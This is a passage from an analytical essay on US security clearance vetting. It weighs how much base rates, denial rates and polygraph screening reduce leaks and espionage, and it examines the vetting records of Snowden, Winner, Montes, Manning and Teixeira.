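If adjudicators refused everyone with an arrest record, they would remove 35 percent of the offenders but only 5 percent of the people. The rate among those who remained would be 0.65 / 0.95, or about 68 percent, of the original, falling from 1 in 80,000 to about 1 in 117,000. If the government filled the 200,000 vacancies with people who had no arrest record, it could expect about 34 offenders a year instead of 50.

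The base rate doesn't affect the percentage reduction. If Thompson's percentages hold, refusing everyone with an arrest record cuts the rate by about a third, whether there are three offenders a year or 5,000.

Thompson's figures for financial trouble show why positive predictive value is a poor guide to whether a rule is worth having. The table compares arrests and financial trouble with a lottery that refuses one person in ten at random:

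| Grounds for refusal | Share of offenders refused | Share of others refused | Refused people who would have offended in a year | Fall in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest record | 35% | 5% | 1 in 11,400 | 32% |
| Financial trouble | 47.5% | 10% | 1 in 16,800 | 42% |
| Lottery | 10% | 10% | 1 in 80,000 | 0% |

If Marsh is more than 90 days behind on her credit cards, she has one of the financial problems that Thompson counted. This is weaker evidence against her than an arrest would be. But refusing everyone with such problems would lower the rate more than refusing everyone with an arrest record, because more of the spies had financial problems. It would also exclude about 400,000 people instead of 200,000.

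These reductions depend partly on the gap between spies and their colleagues being as wide among applicants as it was in Thompson's sample, and it could easily be narrower. If 15 percent of applicants had arrest records, the government would have to turn away three times as many people, and the reduction would be 24 percent instead of 32.

Refusing a person also prevents the offence only if no one else commits it instead. A foreign intelligence service that wants a particular document may look for another employee with access to it. An employee who would have leaked out of personal conviction is less likely to be replaced, because no one was looking for a leaker. The calculation therefore fits leaks better than recruited espionage, although its figures are based on spies.

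Even if both assumptions hold, over 20 years the government would refuse roughly 630 people with arrest records for each offence it avoided. Some officials would gladly accept that to prevent another disclosure on the scale of Snowden's. This tradeoff looks much worse if the typical offence is minor, or if some of the 630 had skills the government badly needed.

### What the actual number of refusals can achieve

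The government refuses far fewer applicants than have an arrest record or a debt. The Defense Department refused only 0.22 percent of cases in fiscal 2021. Among the ten unnamed agencies in ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, six denied 0.2 percent of initial cases or fewer, and the other four denied between 2.6 and 5.9 percent. ODNI's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* gives a higher rate for the CIA, 8.5 percent.

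How much these refusals lower the rate depends on how much likelier adjudicators are to refuse a future offender than anyone else. Nobody knows that figure. The table tries two guesses, one modest and one equal to Thompson's ratio for arrests:

| Share refused | Fall in the rate if offenders are twice as likely to be refused | Fall if they are seven times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% (Defense, 2021) | 0.2% | 1.3% |
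| 5.9% (highest of ten agencies, 2017) | 6% | 38% |
| 8.5% (CIA, 2015) | 9% | 56% |

Refusing 0.22 percent of applicants, as the Defense Department does, hardly reduces disclosure on either guess. For refusals to cut disclosure by a third, that 0.22 percent would have to include nearly a third of all future offenders, which would make the people refused about 145 times as risky as the average applicant. No criterion in the research identifies a group with close to that much risk.

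The sevenfold ratio is probably too high for most denials. In Jones's table of the 486 contractor denials in 2017, 378 cited financial considerations and 63 cited criminal conduct. In Thompson's data, financial trouble was less than five times as common among spies as among their colleagues.

The official rate may understate how many people the process turns away. Jones reports that in fiscal 2021 the Defense Department's adjudicators also sent about 16,380 preliminary letters warning of an intent to deny or revoke a clearance, and about 1,744 final letters. The department did not explain the difference. Some recipients will have answered the concerns successfully, and others may have given up or left their jobs. If all 16,380 recipients had lost the chance of access, the share refused would be about 2 percent, and even with the ratio of seven, the rate of disclosure would fall by only 12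 percent.

An intelligence agency with a denial rate near zero may also be turning away many people at the earlier suitability review.

Errors in the number of cases can distort a denial rate just as badly. According to Jones, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported that it had adjudicated 839 Top Secret clearances for contractors in one quarter of fiscal 2024, but GAO's auditors found only 142 in the agency's case records. Dividing that quarter's denials by 839 would give a rate about one-sixth of the true one. Errors of that size would make the percentages in the table above rough at best.

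Outsiders can't update the calculation either, because ODNI redacted the 2019 denial figures, citing the need to protect intelligence sources and methods. In an appeal published by the Federation of American Scientists (2021), the requester argued that a count of denied clearances reveals neither.

If the clearance process substantially reduces disclosure among Defense personnel, then, rejection is unlikely to be the main reason. Discouraging risky people from applying could have a larger effect, because the investigation may deter many more people than adjudicators refuse. As with rejection, deterrence lowers the disclosure rate only if it keeps out future offenders at a higher rate than everyone else.

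### The polygraph, tested on ten imaginary spies

Some agencies add a polygraph examination to the background investigation. The polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The most thorough public assessment of its use in security screening is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The council, part of the US National Academies, appointed a committee to review the research, with particular attention to screening at the Energy Department's laboratories.

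The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. On this index 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An examiner can set the threshold for failing the test low, to catch most spies, or high, to spare loyal employees. The last column below applies the formula for the remaining rate to the committee's numbers:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Fall in the rate if everyone who fails leaves |
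|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 76% |
| High | 2 | 39 | 8 | 20% |

About 1 in 200 of those who fail at the low threshold is a spy, compared with about 1 in 20 at the high threshold. But at the high threshold, eight of the ten spies pass. That threshold also classifies more than 99.5 percent of loyal employees correctly, so an agency could truthfully describe the test as very accurate even though it missed most of the spies.

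The committee's example also favors the polygraph by assuming one spy per thousand employees, 80 times the rate in the arrest example of 50 offenders among 4 million people. At that lower rate, only about 1 in 16,000 people who failed at the low threshold would be an offender, and about 1 in 1,600 at the high threshold.

To achieve the 76 percent reduction with the low threshold, an agency would have to dismiss 1,606 people, nearly a sixth of its staff. In a weapons laboratory, many of them would be hard to replace. Rejecting a sixth of applicants would be less disruptive if there were plenty of others. The reduction also depends on a level of accuracy that the committee did not believe a real screening test could reach.

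### Why real accuracy is probably lower

The National Research Council committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all of which concerned specific incidents, usually a mock crime that some participants had committed and others had not. The median accuracy index in the laboratory data was 0.86, already below the 0.90 in the committee's example. Participants who lie in a laboratory risk far less than an intelligence officer, who could lose a career. Studies of real criminal cases had different problems, including examiners who already knew the evidence and examinations that influenced the outcome of the case. The committee thought both kinds of study probably overestimated accuracy.

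Screening is harder than investigating a crime because the examiner has no particular event to ask about. A suspect knows whether he took a certain file home yesterday, but an employee asked whether she has ever revealed classified information may remember an awkward conversation from years ago and not know the truthful answer. She could show signs of lying while telling the truth. The committee found only one field study that directly tested accuracy in screening job applicants, and it was flawed.

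False positives may be more common for some people than for others. The committee cited evidence that truthful people can react in ways that resemble deception when they belong to a stigmatized group or when others believe they are guilty.

Spies may also learn to beat the test. In some laboratory conditions, people who deliberately altered their breathing, thoughts or other responses apparently escaped detection. The committee worried most about opponents with the motive and resources to train for this. If training meant that spies failed no more often than their loyal colleagues, dismissing everyone who failed would not reduce the rate of spying.

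The committee concluded that using the polygraph to screen Energy Department employees meant an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal people and missing too many serious threats. It judged the test too inaccurate for any federal agency to rely on in screening its employees. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the news release that accompanied the study, extended the advice to job applicants. Even when examiners correctly catch an applicant lying about past drug use, they still have to assume that this predicts spying, a difficulty that the rest of the clearance process shares.

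Doctors also use imperfect tests to look for uncommon diseases, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The committee knew of no such test for people who fail a polygraph. It advised agencies that kept using the polygraph to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further, and never as grounds for action against an employee.

Combining several weak signs might help. The committee saw good theoretical reasons to try this but found no serious research on it. Based on Thompson's figures, about 1 in 2,400 people with both an arrest and financial trouble would offend in a year, if the two occurred independently both among spies and among everyone else. That is nearly five times the risk for an arrest alone. But only about eight of the 50 offenders would have both signs, so adjudicators who required both would miss the other 42.

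### Admissions and deterrence

A polygraph can be useful even if it doesn't detect lies, as long as people believe it does. Someone who expects to be caught may decide not to apply, or may confess before the examiner looks at a chart. An employee who knows another test is coming may decide against taking documents home. The committee thought polygraphs probably had some value for drawing admissions and deterring violations, based on field reports and indirect scientific evidence.

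The best argument for keeping the polygraph is that it prompts admissions, and the rarity of spies doesn't undermine this argument in the same way. A confession to espionage that investigators can confirm is far stronger evidence than a suspicious chart, however few spies there are. Most admissions are probably about lesser matters, though. Admitting to undisclosed drug use, for example, only gives the adjudicator another item to weigh. The committee found no agreed standard among agencies for judging answers to security questions, so it is difficult to say whether a minor admission counts as a success.

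Deterrence is also weak because it depends on a belief that the published science contradicts, and a well-prepared spy can read the committee's findings. The committee warned that in a population where serious offenders are very rare, agencies should not expect the polygraph to catch more than a small proportion of those who keep quiet. It also feared that officials who trusted the test too much would relax other precautions, such as periodic reinvestigation and watching for violations at work.

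The Energy Department later reduced the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006 and 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the committee's low threshold, this would reduce the number of loyal employees who fail from about 3,200 to between 320 and 400. It also concentrates testing on the people who could do the most damage, but testing fewer people does not by itself make a failed test more informative.

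Intelligence agencies did not follow the department's example. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016) notes that every agency still required polygraphs despite doubts about their validity, and asks whether the tests would still be needed once agencies could monitor cleared people continuously. A year later, ODNI reported that intelligence agencies' demand for certified examiners had grown, and that competition to hire them was raising costs and delaying clearances.

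## What investigations missed: Snowden, Winner and Montes

Edward Snowden passed two background investigations, and polygraph examinations in 2005 and 2012, before he gave National Security Agency (NSA) documents to journalists in 2013. Vetting can fail like this because investigators overlooked something they could have found, or because there was nothing they could realistically have found. Better investigators would help only with the first kind of failure. Investigators clearly overlooked a good deal about Snowden. It is much less clear that they did so with Reality Winner, who leaked one NSA document in 2017, or with Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba.

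### Snowden's record before 2011

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) is the most detailed official public account of Snowden's career, although much of it is redacted. The committee was openly hostile to him. To avoid interfering with a possible trial, its staff didn't interview Snowden or his colleagues, but spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. The review's dates, which come largely from agency records, are therefore more reliable than its remarks about his character.

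Snowden first received a Top Secret clearance in 2005, when a language research centre at the University of Maryland sponsored him. The investigation produced one piece of adverse information, which was that a woman who knew him did not recommend him for access. A counsellor he had seen recommended him without reservation. He joined the CIA as a contractor, became an employee in August 2006, and went abroad in March 2007 as a computer and communications technician.

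While Snowden was overseas, his supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008. Later in 2008 he asked to leave his post early, and when the CIA refused he travelled home anyway for medical appointments. His supervisors recommended that he not go back.

In March 2009 Snowden applied for a job with an NSA contractor. The NSA checked the clearance database that intelligence agencies share, found nothing adverse about him, and approved him on 7 April. The CIA then added an entry about him, about three weeks after the NSA's check. The content of that entry is redacted. The database should have alerted the NSA to the new entry but did not. According to the committee, officials have since fixed the alerts.

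The database entry did keep Snowden out of a job once. In the autumn of 2010 his employer, by then Dell, tried to move him to work at the CIA, but the CIA refused him access to its information because of the entry. Dell put him on leave for three months, until it found him a job that required no clearance.

| Date | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Top Secret investigation and polygraph | Cleared, with one adverse opinion |
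| March–April 2009 | NSA database check | Approved; no adverse entry yet |
| Autumn 2010 | CIA decision on access | Refused |
| May 2011 | Periodic reinvestigation | No adverse information found |
| Early 2012 | Counterintelligence polygraph | Inconclusive, then passed |

The result of Snowden's 2011 reinvestigation is hard to defend. The contractor that carried it out, US Investigations Services (USIS), reported nothing against him, although the CIA had turned him away a few months earlier.

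After the leaks, the government's counterintelligence chief, Frank Montoya, reviewed USIS's investigation of Snowden. Government Executive's *Snowden's Background Check Deemed Inadequate* (2013) reports his conclusion that the company had interviewed too few people and had not verified Snowden's work for the CIA. The committee, citing the same review, adds that the investigators never tried to speak to Snowden's CIA supervisors. They took his word for what had happened in a past security violation he had reported. They obtained character references only from the two people he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend. ClearanceJobs' *Snowden's Background Check Found Lacking* (2013) mentions a trip to India that he had not reported.

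These are basic failures. A mother and a girlfriend may know an applicant well, but they have strong reasons to protect him and have probably never seen him at work.

### The disputed note from the CIA

What the CIA knew about Snowden in 2009 is still disputed. Eric Schmitt, citing two senior American officials, reported in the New York Times in October 2013 that the agency had suspected Snowden of trying to break into classified files and had decided to send him home, but that nobody had passed the warning to the NSA. Time's *Should Snowden Have Been Stopped in 2009* (2013) says the report was not automatically sent to his next employer because officials had regarded it as a mild complaint about personal behaviour.

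The CIA then denied that it had filed any report of such a suspicion or brought Snowden home because of one. Techdirt's *CIA Warned About Snowden Trying To Get Into Computers He Wasn't Authorized* (2013), a blog post that its author promptly retracted, quotes the spokesman's statement.

Snowden gave his own version in an interview distributed by the Associated Press (2013). He said he had quarrelled by email with a senior manager over a promotion. Months later he noticed a flaw in the software that staff used for their annual evaluations, and with his supervisor's permission he added harmless code to his own evaluation to prove it. The senior manager was furious, he said, and put a critical comment in his file.

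The committee's account overlaps with this. It confirms the email quarrel and says that Snowden "modified CIA's performance review software" by changing a font, after which the CIA recalled him for a talk with its head of technical officers in Europe. It does not mention permission or any flaw in the software. The public part of its text also contains no suspicion that he tried to break into files, which supports the CIA's denial. On the evidence now public, the note was probably about a difficult junior employee who had tampered with an evaluation form, whatever his reasons.

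The committee's statement that Snowden never obtained the equivalent of a high school diploma is also disputed. In a footnote, the committee acknowledges that one of his associates claims to have seen official records showing that he passed the test and received the diploma in June 2004, but it answers that Snowden wrote online in 2006 that he had no diploma. An investigator could have settled this by asking the state that would have issued the diploma. The answer would have mattered to an adjudicator, because a lie about education raises a concern under the Personal Conduct guideline.

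### Would a complete investigation have stopped him?

If USIS had investigated Snowden properly in 2011, it would have talked to his CIA supervisors and heard about the counselling sessions, the trip home against orders and the altered software. It would also have learned that the CIA had just refused him access. Some of his colleagues from NSA sites might have said that he complained about how little information he could see, and that he had tried to get material on the Iraq war that his job did not require.

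An adjudicator with Snowden's complete file could reasonably have refused him under several guidelines, including Personal Conduct and Use of Information Technology. The best evidence that a complete file would have made a difference is that the CIA, the agency that knew his record best, refused him in 2010.

A refusal in 2011 seems more likely than not, but it is far from certain. Most of the conduct was two or three years old by then, and there was no known loss of secrets. An agency that wanted a systems administrator with a clearance might well have attributed the trouble to immaturity. The committee found it unclear whether the NSA would have made a different decision in 2009 had it seen the CIA's entry.

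Denying the clearance would not have meant that anyone had foreseen the leak. The adjudicator would have rejected the technician for being argumentative and disliking the chain of command, and very few of the many technicians who fit that description copy documents for the press.

A good investigator's chance of finding signs of the leak itself depended on when Snowden began to consider it. He told his interviewer that he came to the decision gradually, starting from his time in Geneva, and that reading a classified report on warrantless wiretapping helped settle it. According to the retracted blog post, a colleague in Geneva recalled that he was already having a crisis of conscience. Another colleague, from his first years with the NSA contractor, remembered him objecting that government surveillance had gone too far. An investigator who questioned his colleagues in 2011 might have heard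 both accounts.

The same investigator might equally have heard that Snowden had no objection to surveillance. The CIA's records of the counselling sessions mention no ethical objection. A later colleague in Hawaii recalled Snowden defending Chelsea Manning, but also said that Snowden had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work. People say different things to different colleagues, and a remark about surveillance seems revealing mainly because we now know about Snowden's disclosures.

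The committee puts more weight on a grievance. In June 2012 a manager rebuked Snowden for copying a senior executive into an argument about a failed software update, and about three weeks later, on 12 July, he began copying documents in bulk. Snowden has called the Director of National Intelligence's March 2013 testimony his breaking point, but by then he had been collecting documents for eight months and had contacted two journalists. This weakens his claim about the testimony but doesn't rule out a principled motive, since someone can resent his managers and also believe that a programme is illegal. In any case, the rebuke came 13 months after the reinvestigation, so no investigator could have reported it.

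The government believes that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents, most of which, according to the committee, had nothing to do with privacy. He says that he gave everything to journalists in Hong Kong and took no copies to Russia, which granted him asylum in August 2013. He faces charges under the Espionage Act and had not returned to stand trial when the committee reported.

### USIS and the missing reviews

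Snowden was reinvestigated while, according to the government, USIS was systematically skipping required work. The Office of Personnel Management had created the company in 1996 by privatising its own investigators, and then paid it to do much of their former work. The contracts required USIS to review each finished investigation for quality before submitting it.

The Justice Department alleged that from at least March 2008 to at least September 2012, USIS submitted cases as complete when some of the reports in them had never had this review. Staff called the practice "dumping" or "flushing". The Center for Public Integrity reported that at least 665,000 investigations were involved, which was almost 40 percent of the company's cases in that period, according to JURIST's *DOJ brings fraud charges on background check firm that cleared Snowden* (2014). The Center also reported that the government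 accused USIS of improperly collecting $11 million in bonuses, partly for working fast. Blake Percival, a former USIS executive, filed the original whistleblower lawsuit, and the government joined it.

USIS went bankrupt in February 2015. It later settled by giving up at least $30 million that it said the government owed it, or about $45 for each investigation. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

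JURIST describes the 665,000 investigations as faked, but the allegation is only that they skipped final review. The interviewers may still have seen everyone they should have, and the review exists to catch the cases where they did not. Snowden's file had gaps of this kind, with no call to his previous employer and no references from outside his household. But the dates alone do not prove that his investigation was among the 665,000, and USIS said in 2013 that the federal inquiry into its work was unrelated to his case.

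If the allegations are true, nobody had properly checked roughly 40 percent of the USIS files marked complete, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a clearance as a guarantee. The office paying for the work apparently did not notice for years.

They provide very little evidence about prediction. If thorough investigations keep out future offenders, people whose files missed the review should later have disclosed secrets more often than the roughly one million people whose files were reviewed. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, and it might not be very informative. Suppose that all 665,000 people held clearances and offended at the rate of 50 a year in 4 million, the assumption used earlier for arrest records. About eight of them would offend each year even if the reviews made no difference. At the rate of known cases in Herbig's collection, roughly three a year,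 there would be only about one offender in the group every two years, and researchers could need decades of data to detect a difference between the groups.

Offenders are so rare that a careless investigator and a careful one will have nearly identical records. An agency therefore couldn't tell which investigators were doing the job by counting the spies who got past them. For the same reason, USIS could have gone on for a long time without a disaster to expose it.

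### Winner

Reality Winner's public history contains much less for an investigator to miss. She served in the Air Force as a linguist for about six years, held a Top Secret clearance, received a commendation, and left at the end of 2016. In February 2017 she joined an NSA contractor in Georgia. That May she printed a classified report about Russian attempts to hack a supplier of voting software and local election officials in the United States, and mailed it to the news site *The Intercept*. She has said she wanted the public to know what had happened. The FBI arrested her in June, and she later pleaded guilty and received a 63-month sentence.

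The report Winner leaked dated from the same month she printed it, so she could not have been planning to leak it when the contractor hired her in February. At most, vetting could have detected a general readiness to leak.

The only obvious clue in Winner's case was her criticism of President Trump on social media, which an investigator could have read. The House Intelligence Committee says it had already instructed the Director of National Intelligence to set rules on whether and how the clearance process could use such publicly available information.

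But an adjudicator probably had little basis for acting on Winner's posts. Disliking a president is lawful and very common. The nearest guideline, Allegiance, is aimed at extremists, and criticising an elected politician is not extremism. A rule that counted such posts against people would have excluded a large part of the workforce after every election. Under the whole-person concept, adjudicators also had to consider favourable evidence, such as her good service record.

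Her security file may contain something worse that has never become public. Based on what is known, though, a careful investigator who followed the guidelines correctly would have cleared her.

### Montes

Ana Montes became one of the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analysts on Cuba while secretly working for the Cuban government. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. She pleaded guilty in 2002 to conspiring to commit espionage and received a 25-year prison sentence. She spied because she opposed US policy in Latin America, not for money.

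By the usual public account, Cuban intelligence recruited Montes before the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985. If this is right, her case tests vetting in a way that Snowden's and Winner's cannot, because she already had the kind of allegiance that vetting is meant to find, and investigators missed it. Most spies turned after they were cleared, so investigators would have had to predict a change of heart to identify them during vetting.

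It isn't surprising that a background investigation would miss an agent who is already working for another government. She will lie on the questionnaire. If she and the intelligence service are careful, their relationship leaves no bank or court records, and her friends can't report what she has never told them.

The Foreign Influence guideline works well for detecting open ties, such as Ellen Marsh's parents-in-law, because most people have no reason to hide their relatives. But a foreign intelligence service can read the guidelines too, and it has reason to choose an agent who is solvent and sober and has no family in its country. Where recruiters do this, a clean file is slightly weaker evidence of loyalty than it appears, though very few applicants with clean files are foreign agents.

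One case cannot show how often vetting misses people like Montes. Foreign intelligence services may have tried to place others whom investigators rejected. But a more thorough investigation of the usual kind, with more neighbours interviewed and more credit records checked, would probably not have exposed her.

### Disclosure on principle

Snowden, Winner and Montes all acted largely because of an opinion about what the United States was doing, not because of debt. Snowden and Winner said that they acted for the public, and Montes acted for a cause she believed in. Unpaid bills, arrests and relatives abroad leave records, but a belief that the public is entitled to know something may leave none, and it may not form until the person reads a particular document at work.

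Some traits that adjudicators look for, such as a sense of social responsibility, may even count in favour of someone who would leak on principle. Such a person would say that social responsibility was their motive. An employee who feels no responsibility beyond the job is presumably less likely to go to a newspaper about a programme she thinks is illegal, but few people would want a security service staffed entirely by such employees.

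Screening for the opinions themselves would flag far too many people, because offenders are so rare. If one in ten of 4 million cleared people had at some time criticised government surveillance or secrecy in front of colleagues, and all of the year's 50 offenders had done so too, only 1 in 8,000 of the critics would offend that year. Even that assumes a far better warning sign than any real one. Refusing all the critics would mean losing 400,000 people, and the rest would quickly learn to keep quiet, which would make the sign useless and hide complaints that managers ought to hear.

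In *Unauthorized Disclosure*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Sims (2015) looked for a common characteristic in eleven American cases, including Snowden, Montes and Manning, and found that ten of the eleven offenders were disgruntled employees. This category is too broad to be very useful. It includes ideology, disillusionment and doubtful loyalty, so it covers both a technician angry about a promotion and an analyst devoted to a foreign revolution. Sims also did not compare the offenders with cleared people who never disclosed anything, many of whom are surely disgruntled too. Snowden's CIA colleagues, for example, had complaints about pay and postings, which he collected in a survey and sent to senior managers.

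Sims concludes that managers should watch for changes in the people who work for them, because a crisis that leads to a disclosure often comes long after the investigation. This advice addresses Snowden's quarrel in 2012 and Winner's reaction to a newly written report better than any improvement to the questionnaire would.

Members of Congress seem to have suspected that the process collected the wrong information. After Snowden's leaks, the House committee told the Director of National Intelligence to review whether background investigations and later monitoring should use different information to detect leakers than to detect traditional threats. The committee did not suggest what that information might be, and choosing it is difficult because the obvious candidates are political views and moral convictions.

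### The rejections nobody hears about

Snowden, Winner and Montes are known only because they passed vetting, so their cases alone can't show how well it works. Sims points out that there is no way to determine how many potential spies and leakers the initial screening removed. If adjudicators had turned away a dozen people like Montes in 1985, those people would have gone on to other careers, and neither they nor the adjudicators would have learned what the rejections prevented.

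Counting known offenders does not get around this. Sims quotes figures for Americans arrested or publicly exposed as spies:

| Decade | Spies arrested or exposed |
|---|---|
| 1950s | 5 |
| 1960s | 13 |
| 1970s | 13 |
| 1980s | 56 |
| 1990s | 29 |

The jump in the 1980s could mean that vetting had worsened, that more people were trying to spy, or that the FBI was catching more of those who did. The figures also don't show how many other spies vetting kept out in that decade, if any.

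This argument answers unfair criticism of the process, but it isn't evidence that the process works. Anyone can claim invisible successes for any rule, even one that refuses applicants at random. To support the claim, officials would need evidence that the people they refuse are more dangerous than the people they accept, and the published research on the criteria provides little.

In 2010 the CIA refused to let Snowden back into its systems, and the public knows about it only because he later leaked documents from the NSA. If the NSA had also refused him, he would probably be an unknown IT worker, and anyone who read his file would think he had lost his career over a few arguments and a changed font.

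## Warnings that were known and not acted on: Manning and Teixeira

The investigators who cleared Snowden again in 2011 never spoke to the supervisors who had found him difficult. Before anyone discovered the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Jack Teixeira, people who worked with them had noticed something wrong, and some had raised concerns. Manning sent hundreds of thousands of Army documents to the publishing site WikiLeaks in 2010. Teixeira, a computer technician in the Air National Guard, posted classified intelligence to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023.

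### Manning before deployment

By December 2010 the Secretary of the Army had ordered an inquiry into how the Army had selected and trained Manning, and whether her superiors had missed signs that she was downloading documents she had no need to read. Lieutenant General Robert Caslen led it with a team of six. O'Brien (2012) gathered the press reports and court filings about the inquiry in *Investigations*. Much of their information about Caslen's findings comes from unnamed military officials who spoke to newspapers, so it deserves less confidence than the text of the inquiry would.

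Manning spent about a year at Fort Drum, New York, before her brigade went to Iraq. According to officials, her direct supervisor warned that she had thrown chairs at colleagues and shouted at higher-ranking soldiers, and advised against sending her. A mental health specialist also recommended that she not deploy.

Senior officers sent Manning to Iraq anyway. Two officials said the unit was short of intelligence analysts and needed her skills, and that commanders hoped to deal with her discipline problems there. The officials said that once she was in Iraq, each commander assumed someone else was handling those problems.

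O'Brien identifies the supervisor as Kyle Balonek, then a staff sergeant. In a December 2011 filing, Manning's lawyers said they expected him to testify that in June or July 2009 he told Master Sergeant Paul Adkins, the senior enlisted soldier in the intelligence section, that Manning's emotional problems made her unsuited to military service. They also expected him to say that every month after that he raised the idea of removing her from the Army.

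Balonek said none of this at the pretrial hearing because he invoked his right not to incriminate himself. The filing therefore shows only what the defence expected him to say, and the defence had an interest in showing that the Army had neglected Manning. The dates are also imprecise. According to the filing, Balonek arrived in May 2009 and observed for about 90 days before he spoke to Adkins, which would put the conversation in August.

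Before Manning deployed, her supervisor and the specialist thought she should not go to Iraq, and Balonek apparently thought she should not be a soldier. As reported, none of the advice given then was about her clearance. If commanders had kept her at Fort Drum, she would not have been in the posting from which she took the documents, but she would have remained eligible for access to classified information until someone separately questioned her clearance.

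### Iraq and the report nobody filed

Manning worked at a base in Iraq called Hammer, in a secure room for highly classified intelligence. She later told the court that she began sending documents to WikiLeaks in February 2010.

According to the defence filing, Balonek once found Manning curled up in the brigade's conference room during the deployment, rocking back and forth. In April 2010 she reportedly emailed Adkins about her struggles with her gender and included a picture of herself dressed as a woman. Captain Steven Lim, who had taken charge of the section that February, told Caslen that Adkins had never told him about it.

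These facts do not explain the leak. Many soldiers experience severe distress without disclosing anything, and being transgender is not a reason to disclose secrets. By her own account, Manning had also been sending documents for about two months when she wrote the email. She told the court that she wanted to start a public debate about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

One official said investigators did not fault the Army for recruiting Manning or granting her a clearance, and that they thought something had happened in her personal life after she joined. That might explain why the original background investigation found nothing, but it isn't evidence that her personal life led her to leak.

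According to the filing, Balonek also came across photographs of Manning at what looked like a gay pride parade. The photographs had no bearing on whether Manning could keep a secret. But the armed forces still discharged openly gay soldiers in 2010, so she had good reason to be guarded with the people who were supposed to notice if she was in trouble.

Her supervisors had grounds to report her conduct, especially the outbursts at Fort Drum. A unit can send security officials a report of derogatory information, known as a derog, which asks them to reconsider a soldier's eligibility. A commander can suspend access in the meantime. The section had a special security representative whose duties included starting these reports. According to the filing, Balonek held this role and would testify that he never carried out those duties.

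If that is right, the soldier who worried most about Manning was also responsible for questioning her access, and he took his worries only to his own superiors. According to the filing, Adkins was to blame for what happened next because he had influence over every personnel decision in the section and decided to do nothing.

An official told the Washington Post that Manning's immediate supervisors had also not followed the procedures for protecting the secure room. Captain Thomas Cherepko, who was responsible for securing the brigade's information systems, had said in a sworn statement that "we were given just enough knowledge to screw things up". Caslen wrote to him in March 2011 about his failure to make sure the room was properly certified.

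Caslen admonished Lim the same month, telling him he should have known how Adkins was handling the discipline of enlisted soldiers. A board demoted Adkins for dereliction because he had not taken proper steps to address Manning's problems. By December 2011 the Army had taken action against 15 people named in Caslen's report, though it would not say who they were or what each had done.

A military judge convicted Manning in 2013 and sentenced her to 35 years in prison. President Obama commuted most of the sentence in January 2017.

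### How Teixeira was cleared

In 2018, Teixeira's school suspended him after a classmate overheard him talking about Molotov cocktails, guns at the school and racial threats, according to a prosecution filing described in the Washington Examiner's *Red flags missed on accused Pentagon leaker's access to classified intelligence*. He said he had been referring to a video game. The local police refused him a firearms identification card that year because of the remarks, and refused again in 2019. He enlisted in September 2019.

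In November 2020 Teixeira wrote to the police chief to ask again. Bergengruen's Time article *Digital blind spot* (2023) reports that he cited his new Top Secret clearance and that this time the request succeeded. But the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) dates the decision on his background check to 29 June 2021, months later. He may have had an interim clearance by November 2020, or he may have described an unfinished investigation as finished. If the Inspector General's date is right, the police may have relied on a judgment that adjudicators had not yet made.

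Investigators probably knew about the suspension. In his 2020 gun permit application, Teixeira wrote that he had given them the police reports and school letters, according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KRDO. His claim alone is weak evidence because he wanted the permit, but the Air Force Inspector General confirms that the background check found some negative information, without specifying what it was.

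Adjudicators applied the whole-person concept and cleared Teixeira for Top Secret information and for sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence with extra restrictions. They have not publicly explained why. The Washington Post sued for his investigation file, but DCSA had not released it as of December 2023, according to ClearanceJobs' *5 reasons Jack Teixeira was able to get a security clearance* (2023).

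The decision is fairly easy to understand if the school incident was the main concern. Teixeira had been about 16, and three years had passed. The incident involved remarks, for which he had an innocent explanation, and if he handed over the papers himself, he had also been candid about it. It was a warning about violence and had no obvious connection with secrets. A Pentagon official told CNN that the suspension "clearly would have been a red flag", but he said so after the arrest.

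The Air Force Inspector General found signs in the file that adjudicators could have taken a middle course and put Teixeira under closer monitoring. Instead, they told his wing, at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts, that he had passed. Units did not routinely receive the details of background investigations, so his supervisors did not learn about the doubts behind the result.

### What his unit saw

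Teixeira maintained classified computer networks, which gave him access to the intelligence stored on them. The FBI believes he began posting some of it as early as February 2022 on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. The Air Force Inspector General reconstructed what colleagues noticed after that:

| Date | What colleagues saw | Who learned of it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira viewing intelligence on Top Secret sites | His supervisor | Made no written record |
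| 15 September 2022 | Viewing it again and writing on a sticky note | His supervisor and another member of the unit | Told him to shred the note and stop; wrote a memo |
| 25 October 2022 | Using apparently secret details in questions and answers at a briefing | Leaders at the briefing and his supervisor | Ordered him to stop; wrote a second memo |
| 30 January 2023 | Viewing intelligence again | His supervisor, then senior squadron leaders | Wrote a third memo; gave security officials a much milder account |

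Nobody checked what was on the note or whether he shredded it. At the October briefing he told the leaders that his information was classified but also available from open sources, which they did not believe.

At first Teixeira posted text he had rewritten. Around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents with their classification markings. He reportedly said he was afraid of being caught transcribing documents at work, so he took them home. The confrontations the previous autumn may have taught him to be more careful without persuading him to stop.

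The Air Force Inspector General found that three people in the unit understood their duty to report what they knew to security officials and intentionally failed to. Members who held back feared that security officials might "overreact". When squadron leaders finally went to those officials after the January incident, they did not hand over the memos.

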